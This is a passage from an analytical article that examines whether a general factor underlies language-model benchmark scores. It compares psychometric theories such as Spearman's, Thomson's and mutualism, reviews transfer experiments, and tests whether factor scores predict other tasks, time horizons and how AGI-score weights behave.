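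*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports an even larger figure. With 23 tasks and 10 models, the first component explained 95.25% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only that component. But the paper describes standardising the columns of a 23 × 10 table, which suggests that the columns were models and the rows were tasks. If so, the component shows that the same tasks were easy or hard for all ten models. It doesn't show whether a model that does well on one task also does well on the others.

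A broader set of benchmarks can also make the factors harder to name. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated an earlier principal component analysis with 32 benchmarks instead of 5. Five components still explained about 97% of the variance. The earlier work had linked its components to topics such as reasoning and coding. With 32 benchmarks, one component clearly combined mathematics and coding, but the components generally didn't match clear topics. Five unnamed components could still be combined into a total, but they would make poor categories for an AGI score because they wouldn't show what a model was good or bad at.

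Adding a benchmark can also change which models are in the analysis, since many models have no score on it. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models, each of the five benchmarks had about 20% of the weight in the first component. Adding MMLU-Pro left nine models with complete results. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 62%, and the weight of HumanEval, a programming test, dropped from 20% to about 8%. The effect of the new test can't be separated from the effect of losing ten models.

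### Models from different years

Scores on most benchmarks have risen together for years, which has much the same effect as shared ancestry. In a table that covers several years, later models score higher than early ones on most tests, so the tests correlate even if nothing else connects them. In Krakauer's data, release date alone explained from 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in a benchmark's scores.

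Krakauer assembled results for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and divided them into four periods based on changes in how developers built models. The last period begins with models that work through long chains of reasoning before answering. Krakauer ran a separate principal component analysis for each period on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. The first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% in the second period and fell to 64% in the last. Krakauer describes this as the rise and fall of a general factor in AI and attributes the fall to developers specialising.

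The last column of the table corrects an error in the printed eigenvalues.

| Period | Models | First component | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

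The eigenvalues for four standardised tests must add up to 4. In the last period, the first component explains 64% of the variance, so its eigenvalue is 2.56. That leaves 1.44 for the other three, so the printed value of 1.88 for the second must be wrong. The printed values appear too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. This would happen if the software divided by n when standardising the scores and by n − 1 when computing the correlations. The corrected figures for the two middle periods match those Krakauer gives in an appendix.

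The correction matters because Krakauer counts a second eigenvalue above one as a sign of a second factor, and finds such an eigenvalue in the first and last periods. After the correction, only the last period still has one. It is very weak evidence of a second factor, because that period has only four models. Four models allow at most three components, and since the eigenvalues add up to 4, those three must average 1.33.

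The fall to 64% is also weak evidence. In Krakauer's simulations, when the scores of seven models were shuffled at random, the first component explained 64% or more of the variance about one time in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often. The figure for the last period is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. Krakauer acknowledges four models are too few to confirm a second factor and calls the result descriptive.

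The earlier fall, between the second and third periods, is based on slightly more data. The first component's share dropped from 92% to 80% on the four benchmarks, and from about 91% to 77% when Krakauer added GPQA Diamond. Release dates explain little of the drop, since the models in each period came out within about a year of one another. In both periods, the first component was clearly stronger than chance would produce.

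The size of the drop is much less certain. The average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73, but a single correlation of 0.73 among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. The third period was also shorter, and its models scored higher on average, so they may have been closer in general ability, which would weaken the correlations even without any specialisation. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 because general ability explains 80% of the variance in each. Among models whose general ability varies half as widely, the same tests would correlate at 0.5.

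The decline almost disappeared when Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the components at each step. On the four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This is reassuring for anyone who wants stable weights, but it doesn't rule out a recent change, because the early models remain in every later calculation and the time trend keeps the correlations high.

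To remove that trend, Krakauer subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, and 81% instead of 93% across 22 models and four benchmarks. Parallel analysis still supported keeping only the first component. The trend therefore inflates the first component's share of the variance by 12 or 13 percentage points in these data, but a dominant dimension remains among models of the same age.

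Krakauer also reports that adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, to the five-benchmark analysis rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, more than any other model did. Krakauer calls this rotation the most consequential result, and suggests that it reflects a change in what general ability means now that models use tools and long chains of reasoning. The effect on the weights is small. If five benchmarks start with equal weights, a rotation of 6.4 degrees could raise one benchmark's weight from 20% to 24.5% at most. On the four-benchmark battery, no new model rotated the component by as much as one degree.

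After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, hidden by the general factor, in which models that are better at one kind of task tend to be worse at another. But the calculation itself produces mostly negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, what remains of a model's scores after removing it must add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one elsewhere. The average correlation is therefore near −0.25 for any such data.

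Removing the time trend doesn't impose this constraint, and it leaves all ten correlations positive. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, for example, correlate at −0.80 after removing the first component but at 0.47 after removing the trend. Models that were good at school arithmetic for their time also tended to be good at graduate-level science for their time. The results do support the weaker claim that some benchmarks are more closely related than others. GSM8K pairs with HumanEval, and MATH with GPQA Diamond, in both analyses. These pairings may not last, since the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was strong in the period to March 2024 and nearly vanished in the next six months, though each period had only seven models.

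### Later evidence on newer models

More recent analyses also find a large first component. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports results on 54 benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Across eight models, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance, while random data with the same number of models and benchmarks would give about a quarter. The figure is close to the 71% in BenchPress, an earlier analysis of tests without agent software. The eight models were chosen to span several levels of capability, which tends to enlarge the first component.

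The researchers also ran models with more than one harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. They interpret the second component as the effect of the harness. An analyst who mistook this component for an ability would give weight to the software around the model. Deriving weights for agents therefore requires scores from a common harness, or at least a way to separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

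These figures don't show the general factor fading. The share for the agent benchmarks is close to the roughly 75% in both Ilić and Gignac's scores from March 2024 and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*. But the batteries differ so much that they could easily hide a real decline, and none of these studies repeats Krakauer's comparison of successive periods. A proper replication would give the same battery to several dozen unrelated models from each period, with a similar spread of overall strength in each. The tests would need to be hard enough to separate the newest models and easy enough to separate the oldest.

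## Whether a general factor shows a general ability

A general factor summarises how scores correlate. The claim that one general ability causes those correlations goes further. For people, that claim is much more controversial, as *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) points out.

If one ability drives every benchmark score, a benchmark with a high loading on the general factor measures that ability well, which is a reason to give it more weight. This argument fails if scores rise together for some other reason.

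### Four explanations from human psychology

Spearman thought *g* had a single source, which he called mental energy. Later psychologists proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that these play a major role in intelligence, but report that psychologists have not agreed that any of them is the single cause.

From 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that test scores can correlate without a single common cause. In his sampling theory, the mind contains a large pool of small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they share elements.

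Suppose the pool has 100 elements that vary independently and equally from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. Test A uses 50 elements picked at random, and test B uses another random 50. On average they share 25, and the correlation is the shared number divided by the number in each test, or 25/50 = 0.5. In general, if each test uses a fraction p of N elements:

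correlation ≈ p²N / pN = p

If the tests use different fractions, p₁ and p₂, they correlate at about √p₁ × √p₂. A single factor would produce the same pattern if each test's loading were the square root of its fraction. For example, tests that use 81% and 49% of the pool would load at 0.9 and 0.7 and correlate at 0.63.

If twelve tests each used half the pool, the first principal component would explain about 54% of the variance, even though almost certainly no element would be common to all twelve. Each test would have to use a little under half the pool to match the average correlation between people's test scores, and about three quarters to match the average of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data.

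Correlations therefore can't decide between Spearman and Thomson. *Measuring mental capacity*, a comparison of the two models, calls them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Critics of sampling theory rely on other evidence. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

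- Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although a narrow test should use few elements.
- Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
- Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, while sampling theory predicts a general impairment.

In a commentary, Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson assumed what he needed to explain, because an element that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability. This is a fair criticism, but the two theories still differ. In Thomson's theory, improving one element slightly raises scores on the tests that use it, while in Spearman's, improving the common source raises scores on every test.

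Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In a simple version of their model, each ability levels off at:

final level = own limit + M × (sum of the other abilities' final levels)

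The limit is the level the ability would reach alone, and M is the strength of the help. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose limits were independent. The correlations were close to zero when M was zero, but rose to about 0.5 when M was 0.05, and a single factor then fitted well. At that value, the solution to the equation makes each ability proportional to its own limit plus 0.2 times the sum of all 16 limits. The abilities correlate because that sum is the same for all of a person's abilities. A simulation without mutual help but with correlated limits, which is closer to Spearman's theory, gave nearly the same results.

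*Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) cites a growing number of studies that favour mutualism over a single cause. But van der Maas helped to develop mutualism, so its assessment is not neutral.

Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, builds on Thomson's theory. Every test needs some processes specific to its content, such as knowing words, and others that many tests share, such as controlling attention. Weak attention limits performance on all the tests that require controlling it, and a large vocabulary can't fully make up for this. In this theory, the general factor summarises several shared processes.

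Krakauer notes that under the sampling, mutualism and process overlap theories, the general factor exists as a statistical result but is not a single ability.

### What the explanations mean for language models

Each explanation has a counterpart for language models, and developers' decisions are another possible explanation. The table shows what each explanation predicts if a developer trains a model on one ability.

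| Explanation | Why scores rise together across models | Effect of the training on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One mechanism works better in some models than in others | All improve, if the training improves the mechanism |
| Sampling | Models have learned different amounts of a large pool of facts and skills, and benchmarks use overlapping parts of it | Each improves in proportion to the overlap |
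| Mutualism | Learning one skill makes others easier to learn | Others improve or become easier to learn |
| Process overlap | Many benchmarks need the same few processes, such as following instructions or keeping track of a long text | Others improve if the same process was limiting them |
| Developers improving everything | Developers with more money and data improve every ability | None |

Krakauer suggests that the shared mechanism could be training to predict text or the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. But something that all models share equally cannot make their scores differ, so the mechanism would have to work better in some models, perhaps because they are larger or had more training. Similarly, models trained on much the same text would differ only in how much they had learned from it.

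Krakauer also looked for signs of a mechanism in the data and, after removing the general factor, found a contrast between GSM8K and the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond in two successive periods. Krakauer takes this stability as a sign that the models process the two kinds of task differently. However, the contrast would also persist if developers kept making the same choices, and both periods had few models.

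### The "deep" and "contingent" readings

Epoch AI's article on Claudiness reduces the question to two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all the tasks. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

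According to the article, the history of AI offers support for both the contingent world and the deep world. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played at a superhuman level but could do nothing else, as in the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, since training them to predict ordinary web text was enough to beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

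The author sees two signs that the present is closer to the contingent world:

- **Claudiness.** Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics.
- **Specialised training data.** Developers are spending heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if ability transferred freely.

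The author calls Claudiness a weak sign and the spending on specialised training data a stronger one. Claudiness counts against the strictest version of the deep world, in which a developer could not improve one ability more than another, but the component was barely distinguishable from noise. The author acknowledges that the spending is also ambiguous, because training on specialised tasks might improve other abilities too. A developer might buy the data for that reason.

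The author proposes testing models on something unusual they were not trained on, and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. There is also a selection effect, since benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention. The answer affects forecasts as well as weights. If the general dimension is contingent, models would keep improving across the board only while developers had the resources to work on every ability.

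### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac ask whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill and knowledge gained through preparation. Either could produce positive correlations. Spearman's own table consisted largely of school subjects, which pupils had been taught.

The argument that the general factor shows achievement rather than ability depends on whether the test questions are new to the models. Gignac and Szodorai define artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete novel tasks, and a model trained on much of the internet may have seen something similar to almost any test question. Ilić and Gignac add that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and make mistakes that even people of fairly low ability would avoid.

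For the other side, Ilić and Gignac cite a challenge from the psychologist Douglas Detterman. After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Detterman objected that IBM had built it for that purpose. He proposed giving computers new IQ tests written by experts. At the easier level, engineers could add data and methods to suit the tests, while at the harder level the computer could use only what it already had. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have partly met the harder challenge, because developers know they should not train models on the benchmarks used to evaluate them. This is generous, since a developer can avoid the exact questions and still train on thousands of similar ones.

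In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) measured how much this kind of preparation matters by giving every model the same short training before testing it. The models practised first on one question with a known answer, and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, earning a reward when an answer matched the one they gave most often.

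Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored an average of 27 percentage points below versions of it that other developers had tuned for reasoning. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared. The main exception was a version trained on the output of a stronger model, which kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The training may also have taught the original model some mathematics, but it supplied no correct answers, so the model probably relied mostly on what it had already learned.

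Uneven preparation could weaken or strengthen a general factor. Rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed better after the training, so uneven familiarity had masked some of what the tests had in common. But if a score matrix mixes original and tuned models, differences in preparation can raise or lower scores on many benchmarks at once, which would strengthen the general factor.

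### Differences between models and structure inside a model

Differences between models may have little to do with how any one model works. Suppose every model had one part for arithmetic and a separate part for reading, and every developer improved both in proportion to its budget. Scores on the two abilities would correlate almost perfectly across models, even though disabling the arithmetic part of any model would leave its reading unchanged.

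Conversely, a single mechanism behind both abilities would contribute nothing to the correlation if it worked equally well in every model.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar division within psychology, where research on how the mind works has developed separately from research on how people differ. Mutualism shows why one can't simply replace the other. In the simulation, one person could score well because of unusually good memory processes and another because of unusually good language processes, even though a single factor described the whole group. Savi and colleagues describe a theory that goes further by giving each person a unique network of facts and procedures, and it still produces positive correlations across people.

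Two models with the same general score could have reached it in different ways. To find out how abilities are related inside a model, researchers have to change the model and see what else changes.

### Training one ability and testing others

One way to do this is to train a model on one ability and measure its performance on others. Recent experiments have mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

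In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain. The logic problems were puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each version gained on each test.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
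| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model improved at mathematics almost as much after training on logic as after training on mathematics, but it improved greatly at logic and at puzzles only when trained on each directly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics before the experiment, so almost any further training could elicit that ability. They suggest it had been trained on much less logic and far fewer puzzles.

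These results don't fit either of Epoch AI's two worlds in its pure form. If there were a single ability, training should have raised all four scores substantially, and if abilities were fully separate, training one should not have affected the others. The results also don't fit the simplest version of Thomson's theory, in which tests sample elements at random and training improves all the elements a test uses. In that case, training on logic should give every other domain about the same fraction of the gain it would get from its own training, but the fractions were 94% for mathematics, 49% for science and 13% for puzzles. The sampling theory could still be right if some domains share many more elements than others.

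Some of the apparent transfer may have little to do with the abilities named in the table. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at about 8 to 11%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics or logic raised its score, but it stayed below 25%. The gains could come just from learning to finish its answers in the expected form.

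An earlier study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), found a similar division. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved with training on other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and questions about tables improved little. Scores on harder mathematics and coding tests also improved considerably less than scores on easier ones. This would be expected if training on other domains mainly helps models use abilities they already have.

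*REASONING GYM* (2025) interprets its results more optimistically. Training on games improved the model's performance on algebra by 21.8% and on a group of tasks labelled cognition by 13.1%, which the paper attributes to a transferable skill at satisfying several constraints at once. But the model stayed poor at the games, so it may instead have picked up more general habits, such as working through a problem before answering.

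How far training in one ability improves another also depends on the model, not only on the two abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that some models trained on mathematics improved in other domains and others did not. Cheng, Huang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

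Cheng and colleagues explain this by a change in which strategies a model tends to use. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after training, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their account, training improves performance on another task if that task requires the strategies training favoured, and worsens it if the task requires the ones training suppressed. This resembles sampling theory, with strategies as the shared elements, except that strengthening some elements weakens others.

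About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. That doesn't show that the strategies were new, because a strategy the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

All these experiments are limited as evidence about the general factor because they add a little training to a finished model, while many of the differences between models arise earlier, when developers choose a model's size and main training data. A more direct experiment would train several models from scratch, varying the amount of data for one ability and keeping everything else the same. Researchers could then give all the models equal practice with the test formats, as Wang and Heckel did, and check which other abilities had changed.

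## Whether factor scores predict results on other tasks

Whatever causes the general factor, researchers can check whether factor scores predict how models do on tasks outside the battery. This is a stronger test of the weights than how much variance they explain. The first principal component explains as much variance as possible by design, and adding a near-copy of a benchmark can raise its share without improving predictions on other tasks.

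In a held-out test, like the ones Kearns ran, the analyst calculates factor scores without one task, fits the relation between those scores and the task's results on some models, and uses it to predict the results of other models. Weights that only reflect quirks of the battery should predict poorly. Accurate predictions show that the factor scores carry information about the task, but not that the abilities behind them are important.

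### Forecasting with principal components

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this approach to forecasting. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers usually find one by training a family of models at several sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used published scores for 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks.

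The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The researchers interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the three components to accuracy on a new task:

predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))

Here S₁ to S₃ are a model's scores on the components, and the analyst estimates a and the three b values separately for each task.

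For most tests, they fitted the curve on 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B, and predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. They tried three kinds of target:

- **"Emergent" tasks**, such as unscrambling words, on which small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. The components predicted these much more accurately than training compute did.
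- **Agent tasks**, which take many steps. The researchers held out the top 10% of models, including GPT-4, and predicted their results accurately from weaker models. With so few models held out, this is a small test.
- **Prompting methods**, such as asking a model to reason step by step. The components again predicted the results better than compute or model size.

Three components gave the most reliable predictions overall. The second and third together explain only about 17% of the variance, so components that explain little variance can still help with prediction.

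The method missed the trend on a task of writing words in phonetic symbols, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tested the skills involved. Its predictions were also somewhat too low when the researchers held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks.

### Different tasks need different weights

Ruan and colleagues published the fitted formulas, which convert the components back into weights on the original benchmarks. The table shows these weights for five targets. The weights apply to scores between 0 and 1, so only their relative sizes within a row matter here.

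| Target | Two largest weights | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | HumanEval 2.63, MMLU 2.34 | GSM8K −0.42 |
| AgentBoard (also agent tasks) | HumanEval 3.36, GSM8K 2.28 | HellaSwag −0.55 |
| Unscrambling words | HellaSwag 5.73, ARC-C (school science) 3.02 | TruthfulQA −1.06 |
| Questions in Persian | GSM8K 2.89, MMLU 2.08 | TruthfulQA 0.36 |
| Three-digit subtraction | XWinograd (pronouns in several languages) 34.27, HumanEval 20.39 | WinoGrande −7.96 |

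Programming gets the largest weight for both collections of agent tasks, which seems reasonable. But school arithmetic, tested by GSM8K, has the second-largest weight for one and a negative weight for the other. The last row is stranger, because working out what pronouns refer to in several languages has little to do with subtraction. The researchers had left GSM8K out of that formula to make the test harder, so the weight went to other benchmarks whose scores happened to vary in a similar way.

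These weights are useful for forecasting, but they would make a poor AGI score. If arithmetic or everyday reasoning had a negative weight, a model's total would fall as it improved at that skill. The best weights also depend on the target being predicted, so someone would still have to decide which targets matter and how much.

### How the method has fared since

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted results on the emergent tasks well. Their predictions for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat inaccurate, but still better than predictions from compute.

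In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version with only the first component, using 38 models and six harder benchmarks. For each benchmark, they left that benchmark out of the component, fitted the curve on earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones. The table shows the typical error, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

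| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The first component predicts a new benchmark to within about 7 percentage points, better than a rating based on people's votes. These errors apply when the model's other scores are already known. To forecast the scores of future models, Pimpale and colleagues first had to predict the component from the release date. For models that were the best of their time, this method had an error of 0.082, against 0.125 for predicting the benchmark directly from the date. Few models qualified, and some test periods lasted only two months.

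The published forecasts for software and cybersecurity agents used Arena ratings instead of the component, because many leading models lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate it, so these forecasts do not test factor scores.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) explains correlations between benchmarks through unobserved abilities and allows for differences between model families. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on test tasks can make performance look more predictable, so forecasts based on factor scores could succeed partly because models were trained for the same well-known tests.

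### When structure and prediction disagree

Louis Yiven Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* used both a structural test and a predictive test to examine whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that other benchmarks don't.

The scores came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 421 configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main analyses used those. Four of the benchmarks were economic:

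- **GDPval** compares the quality of work on professional tasks.
- **Terminal-Bench v2.1** tests tasks on a computer's command line.
- **τ³-Banking** tests banking procedures with many steps.
- **τ²-Bench** tests the use of software tools while serving a customer.

The other eight covered science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. Before the analysis, Zhu had set four hypotheses with numerical thresholds, the second of which had two parts.

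| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| 2a. That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variance, more than for any other factor | 50.5% | Yes |
| 2b. Removing the effect of date weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after removing the effect of date | Only one factor kept | No |
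| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than a plain average | Improvement clearly above zero overall, and on most of the four benchmarks | Clear overall and on three of the four | Yes |

The near miss on 2b means little because the 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and the fall was 24.1 points when Zhu counted each base model only once, as the original plan specified.

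To test the third hypothesis, Zhu also fixed the number of factors at three. All four economic benchmarks then loaded mainly on one factor, at 0.50 or more. Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge (0.69), also loaded mainly on that factor, though neither counted as economic. The factor therefore wasn't specific to paid work, even in the solution most favourable to the hypothesis.

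For the fourth, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The table shows how much of the variance in the held-out scores each method predicted.

| Predictors | Variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 45.9% |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 77.1% |
| First factor alone | 11.0% |
| Three factors | 80.8% |

The low figure of 11% probably comes from the formula for the factor scores, which ignores the correlations between the three factors. Ignoring them removes from each score most of what it shares with the other two, including most of general ability. The 11% does not show that a general factor predicts badly. The benchmarks correlate at 0.79 on average, so a score on a single general factor would be almost the same as the plain average.

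Predicting from three factors instead of the plain average reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The improvement held when Zhu used between two and five factors, but the plain average did better with two methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall.

Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks, and by slightly more on average than for the economic benchmarks, so those weren't special in this test either. The battery therefore contains information that a single total leaves out, but that information isn't specifically about economic tasks.

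The two tests give different results mainly because they use different thresholds. With 96 models and twelve benchmarks, parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 1.57, or 13% of the total variance. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, or about 8%, but a factor of that size can still improve predictions.

This is a problem for choosing weights by variance. An analyst who followed parallel analysis would keep one factor and give no separate weight to differences that help predict held-out scores. If the analyst kept the second component and weighted it by variance, it would make up only about 9% of the total, however much it mattered for a particular kind of work. But the three-factor method fitted new weights for each target, so its success supports Zhu's recommendation to report the benchmarks separately and doesn't supply better weights for a single total.

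### Task length and performance at work

Predicting one benchmark from eleven others is still a test within a single battery. For example, Terminal-Bench Hard was among the predictors of Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu did not hold out all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a harder test.

The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR uses to track AI agents, has a more obvious practical meaning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent would complete in half of attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

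General scores track time horizons closely. When Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly double the time horizon. Eseandre Mordi reported that the index explained 92% of the variance in horizons. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reported more than 99% for a version that Anthropic calculates with additional internal benchmarks, and predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not properly check this prediction at the time because it considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

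Time horizons differ from job performance. METR notes that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. Agents did worse on messier tasks. They also scored much lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

GDPval comes closer to professional work, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average (*GDPval*, 2025). Zhu's three factors predicted 88% of the variance in GDPval scores. Zhu also describes a study of ten models in which benchmarks for particular occupations predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks in most comparisons. Both results suggest that measures of narrower abilities can improve on predictions from a general score alone.

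But GDPval is also a benchmark, and its tasks lack much of the context of a real job. No study seems to have tested yet whether factor scores predict results in workplaces, such as how much of an agent's work an employer can use without corrections. The evidence that machine-derived weights predict economic usefulness is therefore still indirect.

### Predictions among the strongest models

A general score can predict well across all models but poorly among the best ones. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For example, height predicts basketball ability fairly well among all adults, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

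The size of the effect follows from a simple formula. Suppose a general score explains a share R² of the variance in some outcome across all models. In a group whose general scores have only u times the usual spread, the share becomes:

R²u² / (1 − R² + R²u²)

If factor scores predict results on another task with an R² of 92% across all models, R² falls to 74% in a group whose factor scores have half the spread, 42% with a quarter and 10% with a tenth. These figures assume a linear relation and the same typical error in every group. R² falls because the models in the narrower groups differ much less from one another, not because the predictions are less accurate in absolute terms.

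Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that the range of models affects such correlations. METR's horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart rank similarly on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

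Epoch AI's index gives 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 147.1 for OpenAI's o3, both from spring 2025. At 5 points per doubling of time horizon, o3's horizon should be about 1.4 times as long as Gemini's. According to tdko in an online discussion, METR measured horizons of 39 minutes for Gemini and 90 minutes for o3, a ratio of 2.3. The comparison is slightly inexact because the index score is for the March version of Gemini and METR tested the June version.

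A later prediction had a similar error. According to Mordi, Epoch AI's index implied horizons of about 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 6.6 hours (394 minutes) for GPT-5.2, according to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*. Some of the gap may come from METR's move to a larger set of tasks. Still, the measured horizon was 1.9 times the predicted one, the same ratio as between the longest and shortest of the three predictions. An error of that size matters little when tracking years of progress, but it is large enough to change the order of these three models.

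Narrower scores don't always predict better. The same newsletter describes a newer model that scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, a large improvement, but had a horizon of 390 minutes, almost the same as GPT-5.2's. Weights for comparing current models, whether from a general factor or narrower ones, therefore need testing on models of similar strength, because a high correlation across several years of models is not enough.

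## How much the choice of weights changes an AGI score

Changing the weights usually has little effect on how models rank, but it can have a large effect on how close to AGI they appear to be. The size of the effect on rankings depends on the correlation between the totals that two sets of weights produce:

correlation = w′Rv / √(w′Rw × v′Rv)

Here w and v are the two lists of weights for standardised tests, and R is the table of correlations between the tests. To calculate w′Rv, the analyst pairs every weight in w with every weight in v, multiplies the two weights in each pair by each other and by the correlation between their tests, and adds up the results.

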